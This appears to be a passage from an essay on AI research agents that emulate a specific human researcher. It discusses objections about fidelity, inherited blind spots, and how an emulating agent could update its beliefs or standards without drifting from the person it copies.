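Some people would say that none of this matters if the research is good. If Ruth's agent proves a theorem and other mathematicians verify the proof, it makes no difference whether she would have proved it the same way. A laboratory that wants to know which idea to try first may also do better with a system that imitates nobody than with an imitation of Ruth. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a system that outperformed human experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work, without running the experiments.

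Ruth may also be a poor model to copy. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* argued that designers should aim for something better than a human from the start, since people are easily manipulated and often behave badly. Another replied that it would be enough to emulate people who are good at the things that matter. But a faithful imitation of even an excellent researcher would include her blind spots, and many copies would share them.

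The objection is convincing where other people can check the work. It is weaker for decisions such as which risk to study or whether an argument for a system's safety has a gap. People often can't fully check these decisions themselves, so they rely on someone whose judgement they trust. Fidelity would be most valuable here but also hardest to measure, because there is no known correct answer to compare against. The system that predicts research outcomes has a similar weakness. Its developers describe it as a black box that may rely on misleading patterns.

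Another objection is that an agent protected from all change could not do research. If an experiment refutes Ruth's favourite hypothesis on day 30, the real Ruth would give it up. An agent that kept defending the hypothesis because she favoured it in her interview would be imitating her badly and doing bad science. Weekly restarts could make this worse if they deleted the agent's reasons for abandoning an idea along with its notes about itself.

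A partial answer is to let the agent's beliefs about the project change freely while protecting its standards, such as how much evidence Ruth requires before she believes a surprising result. But Ruth's own standards might change too. After losing two months to a faulty dataset, she might start checking every dataset by hand. An agent that does the same after a similar loss could be learning as she would, or overreacting to one bad experience. Asking Ruth would help, but she would have to imagine the loss, and people are sometimes wrong about how they would have reacted.
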